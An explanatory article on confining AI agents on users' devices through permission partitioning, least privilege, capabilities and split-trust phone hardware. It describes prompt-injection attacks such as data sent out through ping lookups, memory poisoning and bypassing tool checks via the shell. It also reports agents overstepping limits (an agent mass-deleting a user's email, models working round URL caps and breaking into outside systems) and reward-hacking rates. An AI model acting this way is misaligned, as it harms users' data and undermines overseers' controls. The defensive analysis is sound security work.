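# Confining AI agents on users' devices by partitioning permissions

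## Why confine an AI agent from outside instead of relying on it to obey?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open files, send messages or operate apps for its user. Confining an agent means setting up the phone or computer so that the agent cannot access certain files and accounts or perform certain operations, whatever the model outputs. One way to do this is permission partitioning, which divides a device's resources and rights into separate sets so that no single program, including the agent, holds them all.

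Many people run AI agents without confining them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's own machine and is most useful when it can access the user's inbox, calendar, browser and chat apps and start programs, according to Krebs on Security (2026). James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, complained there that far too many people install it on personal devices with no barrier around it. Without a barrier, only the model's training and the user's instructions limit what the agent does with the user's data and accounts.

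### How an agent acts on a device

The model only takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces more text. A surrounding program called the harness carries out any actions on the device. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. In its example, a user asks the agent to find recent emails about an event, summarize what happened, and save the summary to a text file.

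The harness sends the model that request and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a line of text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a mail search for the event's name. Ordinary code in the harness reads the line, runs the search, and sends the emails it finds back to the model as text. The model then outputs the next action, and this repeats until the file is on the disk.

The harness needs the operating system at several points in the loop. A process is a running program with its own memory and an identity, which it normally takes from the user account that started it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, disk and network. A process can open a file only through the kernel, which checks whether the process's identity holds the required permission. A permission is a right to perform a certain kind of operation on a certain resource.

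The permission check compares an identity, an operation and a resource, regardless of who chose the operation. If a user, Ana, starts an agent on a conventional desktop and the model proposes deleting one of her folders, the kernel receives a request from one of Ana's processes to delete one of Ana's folders, and carries it out. Online services behave in much the same way once the agent has Ana's password or an access token (a string of characters that stands in for a password). Phones differ because they already give each app fewer rights than its user has.

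Sandboxes and virtual machines can both limit what a process reaches. In a sandbox, the system restricts a program's access to files, the network and other programs. A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer in software, with its own operating system, so a program inside it has access only to the files and connections that someone chose to provide.

### Three causes of harm

An agent with broad permissions can do damage if it makes a mistake, if an outsider misleads it, or if it bypasses a restriction to finish its task.

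In February 2026, OpenClaw began mass-deleting the email of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security, messages from her phone did not stop it, and she had to run to the computer. A smaller case shows how a model can break a rule while trying to follow it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a web form. It submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected one more confirmation page, a mistake that better obedience would not have prevented.

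An outsider can use prompt injection, placing text in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that this works because there is no clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A user's request and a paragraph from a stranger's web page both reach the model as text. The Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. In direct injection, the person typing to the system supplies the malicious text.

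Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent would break if it ignored every instruction in the text it reads. Tool documentation consists of outside instructions, and an agent that cannot follow them cannot use the tool. An agent asked to summarise one bug report may also find that it depends on a second, and may sensibly decide to summarise both. Whether such a change of plan is welcome depends on where the text that prompted it came from and how far the new plan departs from the original, and current agents have poor information about where their instructions come from. Web browsers faced a similar problem with pages that load further code as they run, and browser makers responded by running that code inside sandboxes.

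A malicious instruction to one AI agent can end up compromising many other people's computers. In January 2026 an attacker opened a public bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and put an instruction to install a certain package in the title. Cline's developers had an AI workflow that read such reports. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update, and thousands of systems ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full access and that their owners hadn't asked for, according to the security firm grith.ai, as cited by Krebs on Security.

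The third cause is persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. This needs neither a mistake nor an attacker. Anthropic used the term for most of the behaviours in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, its 9 October 2026 report on what its Claude models had done on real websites. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, lists exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on public data among the behaviours, and notes that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Search Engine Journal reports that several models used link-shortening services to get past a cap on the length of web addresses. Anthropic had put the cap on some of its web tools partly to defend against injection attacks, so the models weakened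 that defence even though no attacker was involved.

Within the model, these causes need different remedies. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes about confirmation pages, but it is no less persistent and may well be better at finding ways around restrictions. Outside the model, the same control applies to every cause. When a process asks to delete a folder or send a file, the system grants or refuses the request on the same grounds, whatever the reason behind it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same injection attack does little in a tight sandbox with few tools, but can lead to stolen data when the agent can access the whole disk and the stored passwords. However, if the agent has the right to delete at all, a check that ignores reasons cannot distinguish a deletion that Ana wants from one she does not.

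### Requests and limits

Developers can tell a model to stay within bounds in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the harness places ahead of the user's own. Training can make the model more likely to follow such instructions and to prioritize them over text from third parties. Developers can also have a second model review each action the first one proposes and flag the bad ones. The harness may then block those actions mechanically, but the decision to block them still depends on a model's output.

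Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on any of these for security. Their objection concerns the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must withstand attack for a security guarantee to hold. In older systems, its parts behave predictably. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there ever runs as a program. Training a model never to do something, by contrast, works only with some probability, which varies with the input and the surrounding context. They compare this to a memory mark that works only most of the time.

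For example, a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time would work quite well against accidents, since it would stop 99 mistakes in 100. But an attacker can search for wordings that the monitor fails to refuse, then reuse them. No one can currently prove that a language model will always apply a rule, although engineers can sometimes prove this for a small piece of conventional code.

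Whether a rule limits an agent depends on where it is enforced. "Confirm before acting" was only a sentence in Yue's instructions, so the mail service did not enforce it. If the agent had been allowed to read the mailbox but not delete from it, the service would have rejected each deletion with an error, and Yue would not have had to run to stop the agent. A rule in the harness is stronger than an instruction but weaker than a limit set by the service. It is ordinary code, so it does not depend on the model obeying. But the harness, like the agent, usually runs with the user's rights, and an agent that can write to the file holding the harness's rules can change them. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse eleven real attacks and class one, an attack on the coding agent Amp that let the attacker run arbitrary commands, as a failure to protect the trusted parts from tampering.

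Limits also fail, usually because somebody sets them up wrongly. During cybersecurity tests that came to light between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems in four incidents. Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, reports a search through transcripts of recent tests for escapes. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, the search found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach something outside. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none of these cases compromised a system beyond the sandbox.

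That is a developer's report on its own tools, and automated monitors did the searching, so it cannot show that the boundary is unbreakable. Kernels and virtual machines have flaws, and current models are good at finding them. Still, an engineer who finds an open network connection can permanently close it, while nobody can permanently fix the last 1% of a model's behaviour.

Requests can still help. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining them with fixed controls, because fixed controls alone may reduce usefulness too much. It warns only against relying on detection by itself.

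### How often models disobey

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models across 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

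The best of these figures sounds close to safe. Suppose that a user runs an agent 100 times, that each run carries a 0.8% chance of a violation, and that the runs are independent. The chance that a single run goes well is 0.992, so the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. At 4.1% per run the same sum gives more than 98%. A model ten times better than the best, at 0.08%, would bring the figure for 100 runs down to about 8%, but it would be back at 55% after 1,000 runs, which an agent that works all day could reach fairly soon. Gray Swan draws the same moral in a passage that TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes: agents meet such chances many times a day, so small rates add up.

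The 55% is an illustration, not a forecast, because test scenarios do not give the rate in everyday use. Their designers build in an opening for cheating, and no one has measured how often ordinary tasks, such as sorting files, offer one. Failures may also cluster in particular kinds of task, in which case some users would meet several and most would meet none. Finally, cheating on a task is only a proxy for the main concern on a device, which is whether the agent exceeds the limits its user set.

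Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 11%, nearly three times its figure on Gray Swan's scenarios, and Grok scores 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, said that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating in check. No model had a rate of zero on either benchmark.

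Models differ even more in how well they resist planted instructions. In Gray Swan's tracker, attackers who had up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, iAfrica reports. An earlier competition tested whether attackers could hijack agents running on 13 leading models without users noticing, by hiding instructions in emails, documents or code (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from Gray Swan, several AI developers and the British and American government testing institutes ran it. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks, and every model was compromised at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

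Severe cases are much rarer than these percentages might suggest. When Anthropic looked for more incidents like the four break-ins, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A rate that low is less reassuring when one event can empty an inbox or send out a password than when the harm is a lost afternoon's work. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it also conceded that alignment training alone may not be enough to prevent unintended actions.

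## What do least privilege and isolation require?

Engineers worked out how to limit untrustworthy programs in the 1970s, when many people shared one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, explained that older defences such as locked rooms and encrypted lines no longer sufficed, because they keep outsiders away from a machine but don't stop a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program on it. An agent that has read a planted instruction is in much the same position as that user, because it has Ana's account and a stranger may be deciding what it does there.

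Least privilege means that a program should hold only the rights its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Isolation means that programs can affect each other only through defined channels. Both require some part of the system to check what programs do.

### The reference monitor

Anderson divides a system into subjects, such as users and running programs, and objects, such as files and devices. A table with one row per subject and one column per object records what each subject may do to each object. The row for Ana's agent might have "read" under her mailbox, "write" under one notes file, and blanks everywhere else. A reference monitor checks every attempted access against this table and refuses any that the table does not list.

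Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this. It must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He used a Honeywell computer of the time to show how a system can fall short. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this protection switched off. The operating system could not meet the requirements for the mechanism itself, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

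*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges defences for agents by the same three requirements. Rules in a system prompt meet none of them, because their effect depends on the model, while a sandbox on the host computer meets all three. Hooks, pieces of code that intercept each tool call, can be unavoidable and tamper-proof but are harder to verify.

They also ran thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When an agent's file tool refused to write to a certain path, the agent could still write there through the shell, which runs typed commands, because the check covered only the file tool and not the whole process. The experiments covered only non-interactive runs of particular versions and did not measure how often attacks succeed. These limits hardly matter for Anderson's first requirement, because a single working bypass is enough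 to violate it.

The wider comparison in the same paper is less certain. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 11 that work in essentially the same way and 65 that are missing. They based most of these verdicts on reading documentation and reasoning about designs, and tested only 25 of the mechanisms in experiments.

Anderson assumed that the system has correctly identified every user. If an agent runs under Ana's account, even a perfect monitor can check Ana's row of the table instead of one for the agent. The device has to treat the agent as a separate subject before it can restrict the agent more tightly than Ana.

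### Six design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) collected eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Six apply directly to confining an agent.

The best-known principle is least privilege, which Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a right. An agent that summarises email needs to read the mailbox and write one file, but not to delete or send anything. The coding agent Devin had a tool for making a network port (a numbered connection point) public during testing. Planted text on a website led Devin to start a web server that gave access to its entire file system,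 and then to make that server public with the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues blame the tool's excessive permissions, since it could open any port, not just those needed for testing.

Fail-safe defaults mean a program has no access until someone grants it. If the owner forgets to grant a right, the program fails visibly and somebody fixes the mistake. When a program can access everything not forbidden, a forgotten restriction causes no visible failure. Suppose Ana lets her agent read everything except her tax folder. If she later creates a folder of medical letters, the agent can read them, and she may never notice.

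A list of permitted items can also fail if an item is more powerful than it looks. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran "ping", a command that checks whether another computer responds, without asking. Ping first looks up the other computer's name on the network. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which planted text led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside such a lookup.

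Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, and the detour through the shell avoids that check. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust saving the result of a check to make the system faster, because the system must then discard that result when permissions change. If Ana withdraws her agent's access to the calendar at noon but the agent still holds a token from the morning, it may be able to keep reading the calendar until the token expires.

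Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Normal use does not reveal holes in a protection mechanism, because people doing their work do not try forbidden routes, so someone has to inspect the code line by line. If twenty tools each check file paths, a reviewer must read twenty checks, and every new plug-in adds another. A single check in the kernel is easier to review, although today's desktop kernels are far larger than the system Anderson considered too big to test.

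Separation of privilege means that an operation needs two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception can authorize it. For an agent, the second key might be Ana's confirmation before a payment goes out. This works only if the agent cannot give that confirmation itself. An agent that operates the screen could click "Confirm", so the confirmation has to appear somewhere the agent cannot reach.

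The principle of least common mechanism is to minimize the mechanisms that users share, because anything shared can carry information between them. An agent's long-term memory poses this risk because all its tasks share it. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, text in an untrusted document or website planted an instruction in the app's memory, and the app then sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The clipboard poses a similar risk. In another attack that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, a web page got an agent to click a button that copied a malicious command, then open a terminal and paste it.

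Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that these principles "serve best as warnings", not as absolute rules. If a design breaks one, somebody should check whether the resulting weakness matters. This approach is sensible for agents, since an agent that satisfied every principle perfectly might be unable to do much.

### Isolation and confinement

Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. Simple hardware can provide the wall. A register, a small store inside the processor, holds the address where a program's memory begins and the number of locations the program may use. If the memory begins at 10,000 and the program may use 2,000 locations, the hardware allows only addresses 10,000 to 11,999. Only a supervisor program, which runs with a special privilege bit switched on, can change the register. Modern processors use more elaborate versions of the same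 idea to keep processes apart.

But complete isolation has limited use. As Saltzer and Schroeder remark, a user who gets only isolation might as well have a private computer. Ana wants her agent to work on her mail and files, so it must have access to some of them. The difficulty is controlling where the data goes next.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can let a program use private data and be sure that it cannot pass the data to anyone else. Bad output is evidence that the program did its work badly, but a leak usually leaves the customer no sign.

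Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the route the data takes:

- Storage: the program writes the data somewhere that an outsider can read later. An agent could do this by saving Ana's contracts in a folder that she shares with other people.
- Legitimate channels: the program hides data in a message that it has good reason to send. Lampson's example was the bill for the program's services, which could encode a few bits. An agent that may fetch web pages has much more room, because it can put whole sentences into the addresses it requests.
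- Covert channels: the program uses something that nobody intended for communication. It might alternate between heavy computation and heavy disk use, so that another program could read ones and zeros from changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson's simplest rule forbids a confined program from calling any other program, but he considered this impractical. His more usable rule allows calls to programs that are trusted or also confined. If an agent's harness sends Ana's mail to a model on a company's server, it is calling an outside program, so she has to trust that company even if the sandbox on her laptop has no flaws. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, but many agents keep notes between sessions.

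Lampson proposed that the customer, rather than the program, should determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels that remain. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit how much data each channel can carry.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm while only doing its job. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept statistics about its use in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler used its own permission to write there and overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

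The compiler had authority from two sources, the person who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory. It had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. Hardy notes that the code for the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the operators granted the licence.

Li and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection as the same problem, since untrusted input leads a process to misuse its user's authority. In an attack on Operator, OpenAI's former browser agent, a malicious page led the agent to another website's settings page. The attacker had no access to that page, but the agent did because the user was logged in. The agent copied personal details from the settings page and pasted them into a text box that the attacker controlled.

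*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for a right that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a keyless door that opens when the right person walks up. The user's login gave Operator this kind of authority. Because the login applied to whatever the agent did on that website, Operator did not have to choose it or present it for a particular purpose.

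### One file request, handled in two ways

Suppose Ana asks her agent to save a summary in a file called notes.txt. Many systems decide such requests with access-control lists. Each file has a list of the users who may open it and what each may do with it. The agent's process gives the kernel the file's name and asks to open the file for writing. The kernel checks that the process runs as Ana and that the file's list allows her to write, then opens the file.

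Suppose a planted sentence in an email leads the model to name Ana's tax return instead. The kernel goes through the same steps, finds that Ana may write to that file too, and opens it.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. In a system built on capabilities, Ana could pick notes.txt in a dialog that belongs to the operating system. A trusted program would then open the file and pass the agent's process a handle to it, say number 3. To save the summary, the agent asks the kernel to write the text to handle 3. The kernel looks up entry 3 in that process's own table, finds notes.txt with permission to write, and carries out the request. If planted text names the tax return, the agent cannot use the name to reach the file, because no entry in its table leads there and it cannot create one by guessing a number.

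Unix has something similar. In University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a numbered file descriptor for it, so the compiler never has to open a file the user has named. But an ordinary Unix process can still open other files by name, so a sandbox has to remove that ability for the descriptors to limit an agent.

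Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities behave differently once programs start other programs and pass rights around. The two can seem to record the same facts because an access-control list is a column of Anderson's table and a program's capabilities are a row. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the two are fundamentally different.

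Access-control lists and capability systems differ in how finely they separate programs, which is important for agents. An access-control list names the subjects that may use a file, and it is hard to maintain if subjects keep appearing and disappearing. Systems therefore tend to list user accounts, so every program that Ana starts gets Ana's permissions. Capability systems give each running program its own rights, so her agent, her text editor and a sub-agent (a helper that the agent starts) can all have different ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, sub-agents inherited the permissions of the agent that started them.

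Capabilities help an agent less than they would have helped Hardy's compiler. The compiler's code would always have sent statistics to one handle and debugging output to another, whereas a model chooses between handles based on text, some of which an attacker may have written. If Ana's agent has handles for both notes.txt and the tax return, planted text can still lead it to overwrite the wrong file. The main protection is therefore to give the agent few handles, as least privilege requires.

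### Splitting one agent in two

Suppose that Ana's agent can read six data stores: her mail, chats, photos, documents and health records, and the public web. It can send data out in four ways: by email, chat message, web request or file upload. Without a partition, data from any store can leave in any of these ways, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 paths.

The agent could instead be split into two parts. Part A reads the five private stores and has no exit. Part B reads only the public web and has all four exits. The result depends on what the parts may send each other.

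| Arrangement | Paths from a store to an exit | Private stores that can leak |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 |
| A and B with no channel between them | (5 × 0) + (1 × 4) = 4 | 0 |
| A may send free text to B | (5 × 4) + (1 × 4) = 24 | 5 |
| Only B may send to A | 4 | 0 |

Without a channel between A and B, the four remaining paths carry only public data. If A may send free text to B, all 24 paths are open again, because A can copy any private file into a message and B can send it on. The number of paths is the same whether software keeps the parts separate or each part has its own processor and memory, as in split-trust hardware.

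If messages can go only from B to A, A cannot pass private data to B, but a web page that B passes on can still mislead A. A might then delete Ana's mail or put a false account number in an invoice that she later sends. Private data can also leak through what A shows on screen. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, planted text led the assistant to hide private data inside an ordinary-looking link, and the data went to the attacker when the user clicked it. Preventing all leaks therefore also requires stopping A from showing Ana live links.

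Ana may still need something to pass from A to B, such as a decision to book one of several flights. Suppose each message from A must be one of eight fixed options, so it can carry three bits of information. A random 16-character password drawn from the 94 printable keyboard characters contains about 105 bits, so A could pass it to B in 35 messages. An agent that works all day might send that many without attracting attention. The system therefore has to limit the number of messages as well as their content, or let Ana choose each one, much as Lampson's customer would.

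Reducing the paths from 24 to four helps because none of the four starts at a private store. The number of paths doesn't measure risk, since a single email can send out a password.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to specify

Least privilege requires someone to be able to say what a program needs. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this is much harder for agents than for ordinary apps. An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and selects permissions to match, and other people can inspect the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect and no developer who knows its next task. The only guide to what it needs is a request in everyday language from a user who may know nothing about security.

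In their example, a user of GitLab, a website for software projects, asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy (the rules for what the agent may do) before the user typed the request.

The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent should no longer be able to write comments. The system could erase what the agent has read and work out a new policy from the new request. That is secure, but the agent loses information it may need. If the system keeps that information, it has to set new permissions while text from strangers is still in the model's context. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder considered changes of permission during use a major complication. They noted that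 finding out whether someone can read a file also requires asking whether that person can change the file's permissions, and then who can change that right.

A model could draft the policy from the user's request, but the trusted computing base would then again include a probabilistic component. If the model reads only the request, outsiders cannot influence it directly, but requests are often incomplete, as with the bug report that turns out to depend on a second one. In practice, users do much of this work. For example, OpenAI's documentation advises them to "Enable only the connectors needed for the current task" (connectors are links to outside services).

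It can also be unclear where to enforce a policy. Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, but clicks are a poor basis for rules, since one might post a comment and another might delete a project. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a sandboxing system for browser agents that can tell these actions apart because it checks the messages the browser sends to websites. The system relies on information from each website's developers, and automatically turning a user's request into rules about such messages remains an open problem.

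Sometimes an agent needs a secret, such as a key for uploading finished software to one server. Access control can only grant or refuse the key, and granting it doesn't stop the agent from sending it elsewhere. Information-flow control, which labels data and tracks where it goes, is meant to prevent such leaks, but nobody can yet track precisely which inputs to a language model affected which parts of its output.

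These difficulties mostly concern precise rules for each task. Ana or the maker of her device can decide that the part of an agent that reads her health records should have no internet connection without predicting her next request. Such a coarse division gives each part more permissions than any single task requires, so it falls short of least privilege as Saltzer and Schroeder define it. But Ana or the maker can set it up before the agent reads anything an attacker wrote.

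## How does split-trust hardware separate sensitive work on a phone?

A phone maker can build a coarse division of this kind into the hardware. In *Minimizing a Smartphone's TCB for Security-Critical Programs*, Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues (2023) designed a phone whose parts have separate processors and memory and can communicate only by messages. They call this split-trust hardware and wrote an operating system for it, OctopOS. The design is meant for people who bank or control an insulin pump on the same device that runs games and other programs they have little reason to trust.

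A phone relies on its kernel to keep programs apart, so a malicious program that exploits a kernel flaw can take over the whole phone. The paper counts about 1,700 reported vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel since 2016. Phone makers have therefore added trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas where a program can run without trusting the main operating system. Most phones have one based on TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm. The processor switches between a "normal world", which runs Android, and a "secure world", which runs sensitive code.

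Programs in the secure world still share a processor and memory with Android, and attackers have exploited both. In a cache attack, a malicious program infers another program's secrets from traces in the cache, a small, fast memory they share. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits change in neighbouring cells.

TrustZone also gives the secure world access to all of the normal world's memory, access that its programs rarely need. *Aster* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called Boomerang, in which a malicious app gives a secure-world program the address of memory that the app cannot read. The secure-world program, a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, reads that memory and returns the contents to the app.

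### Strong and weak trust

Yao and colleagues call a component strongly trusted if it has to withstand inputs chosen by an attacker, and weakly trusted if it only has to work correctly when nobody is attacking it. A kernel that runs Ana's banking program alongside a malicious game is strongly trusted, because the game can send it any request. The same kernel would be weakly trusted if the banking program were the only program on it and handled its own network traffic. The kernel might still contain a flaw that a malformed request could trigger, but nobody could send it that request.

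*Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022), an earlier version of the team's paper, argues that weak trust is acceptable because designers can test how a component behaves in normal use, outsiders can inspect its source code, and users can check which version is running. Any program must also place at least weak trust in everything it uses, because it depends on those components working properly.

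Weak trust does not protect against backdoors. If someone sabotages a component before it reaches Ana's phone, that component may be dangerous no matter how few programs can access it later. This is an accepted limitation of the design, and its trusted computing base (TCB) lists only the strongly trusted components.

Split-trust hardware aims to make complex components need only weak trust. A component such as a processor starts from a clean state, serves one sensitive program, and then returns to a clean state. The program can verify that it has sole use of the component. An attacker can't reach the component during the session and finds no data left in it afterwards.

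### Four kinds of domain

The phone consists of trust domains, each with its own processor and memory:

- The untrusted domain runs an ordinary operating system, such as Android, and all the ordinary apps. It has a fast processor like those in current phones.
- Each protected domain, which the paper calls a TEE domain, runs one sensitive program at a time.
- Each input or output domain controls a single device, such as the keyboard, the screen, the storage or the network connection.
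- The resource manager decides which domain may use which device and when, and it resets domains between uses.

The resource manager does some of a kernel's work, but the other domains do not trust it, so they check what it has done before relying on it.

The domains share no processor, memory or internal connections, so a malicious game in one domain cannot measure another domain's cache use or disturb its memory cells from neighbouring ones. No software can move the boundaries after the phone is made. Most computers set such boundaries in tables or registers that privileged software can rewrite, as the supervisor program could in Saltzer and Schroeder's simple example, so every other program has to trust that software. Fixed wiring removes the need for that trust, but it wastes some capacity because Android cannot use a protected domain's memory while that domain is idle.

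Part of this idea appeared earlier in *The Case for I/O-Device-as-a-Service* (2019), where Amiri Sani and Thomas Anderson, two members of the team, proposed giving each input or output device its own microcontroller, a small and simple processor. They observed that many devices already have one. That proposal still required trusting the microcontroller's software. The later design avoids this by resetting the device's domain between uses.

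### Mailboxes that nobody can take back early

Domains communicate through hardware mailboxes. A mailbox is a one-way message queue with a writer at one end and a reader at the other. One end is permanently assigned to one domain. For example, the screen's domain is always the reader of the mailbox that carries text to the screen. Wires lead from several domains to the other end, and a switch inside the mailbox connects only one at a time.

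By default, that domain is the resource manager, which can delegate its end of the mailbox to another domain. When it does, it sets a quota of messages and time. It can allow unlimited messages but not unlimited time, so no program can keep the screen forever. The delegation ends when either limit runs out or the program gives up the mailbox. Until then, the resource manager cannot take the mailbox back.

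Withdrawing a program's access to a device early could itself be an attack on split-trust hardware, although security designers usually want to be able to withdraw rights at once. If a compromised resource manager could take the keyboard away while a user was halfway through a password, the user might type the rest into a different program. Malicious apps on conventional phones have similarly covered banking apps with false screens. Yao and colleagues use the term "session availability" for the guarantee that a program keeps a device for a known time or number of messages.

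A program can check what it has received without trusting the resource manager. Each mailbox has a status register that shows which domain holds the delegated end and how much of the quota remains. The domains at both ends can read the register, but any other domain gets a dummy value, so it cannot learn who is using the mailbox. The hardware also wipes the queue whenever control of the mailbox changes.

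The resource manager needs the power to restart domains because that is how it cleans them. But holding the mailbox would be of little use if the manager could restart the processor behind the screen. A small circuit called the reset guard therefore controls the reset signals and blocks a reset of any domain at either end of a mailbox with an unexpired delegation. The design also rules out changes to a domain's voltage or clock speed during a session, since attackers have used such changes to cause errors in TEEs.

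Mailboxes are slow because processors have to copy every message in and out. Conventional computers avoid this with direct memory access, where a separate circuit moves data between a device and memory. The split-trust phone has such a circuit for the untrusted domain, wired only to that domain's memory. A switch called the arbiter connects a device's data either to this fast route or to the queue that the device's own domain uses when it serves a protected program.

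### How a program checks that a domain is clean

Sole use of a keyboard does not keep typed input private if an untrusted resource manager has already loaded software that records keystrokes onto the keyboard's microcontroller. The design therefore uses attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence of the software a component has loaded.

The evidence comes from a Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant security chip. In a conventional computer, this chip records the software of the machine as a whole, which makes it too coarse for checking a single program. On the split-trust phone, each domain has its own register in the chip. When a domain starts, permanent boot code computes a fingerprint of the software it is about to run, and the chip combines this with what the register already holds:

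new value = hash(old value, fingerprint).

A hash is a calculation that turns any data into a short number, or fingerprint, and nobody can practically run it backwards. The final value depends on every fingerprint that went in and on their order, so a program can check whether the right software loaded by comparing that value with the expected one.

The software in each device's domain also adds to the register when it handles its first request, so the keyboard's register has one value just after a reset and a different one once somebody has used the keyboard. A program that finds the first value can confirm that the keyboard has the right software and that no one has used it since the reset.

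### A banking session

The team built a simple banking program that lets a user log in and see a balance. A session runs as follows:

1. The resource manager resets a protected domain and starts the banking program in it.
2. The program asks the resource manager for the screen, the keyboard and the network for a limited time, such as one minute.
3. The resource manager waits until those domains are free, resets them and delegates their mailboxes. It may turn down an unreasonable request, such as one for a very long session.
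4. The program reads the status registers to check that it has sole use of each device and that the quota is as long as it should be.
5. The bank's server sends a random number. The security chip produces a report on the software in the phone that includes this number, so an attacker cannot reuse an old report, and the server checks it.
6. The server sends back the register values that clean keyboard, screen and network domains should have. The program compares them with the values in the security chip.
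7. The program shows Ana a secret that she and the bank agreed on earlier. A fake login page would not have this secret. She enters her name and password and sees her balance.
8. The program watches the remaining quota and asks Ana to stop if it is running low. When she has finished, the program gives up the mailboxes. The hardware wipes their queues and returns control to the resource manager, which resets the domains before another program uses them.

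The warning in the last step is necessary because control of the keyboard returns to the resource manager when the quota runs out, even if Ana is still typing.

Ana also needs the final reset to happen, even though an untrusted component starts it. Yao and colleagues write that a program can verify beforehand that it will, through attestation and measures in the domains' own software, but they barely describe those measures. The boot code that clears a domain is part of the TCB, and an attacker who compromised it could access data from other sessions.

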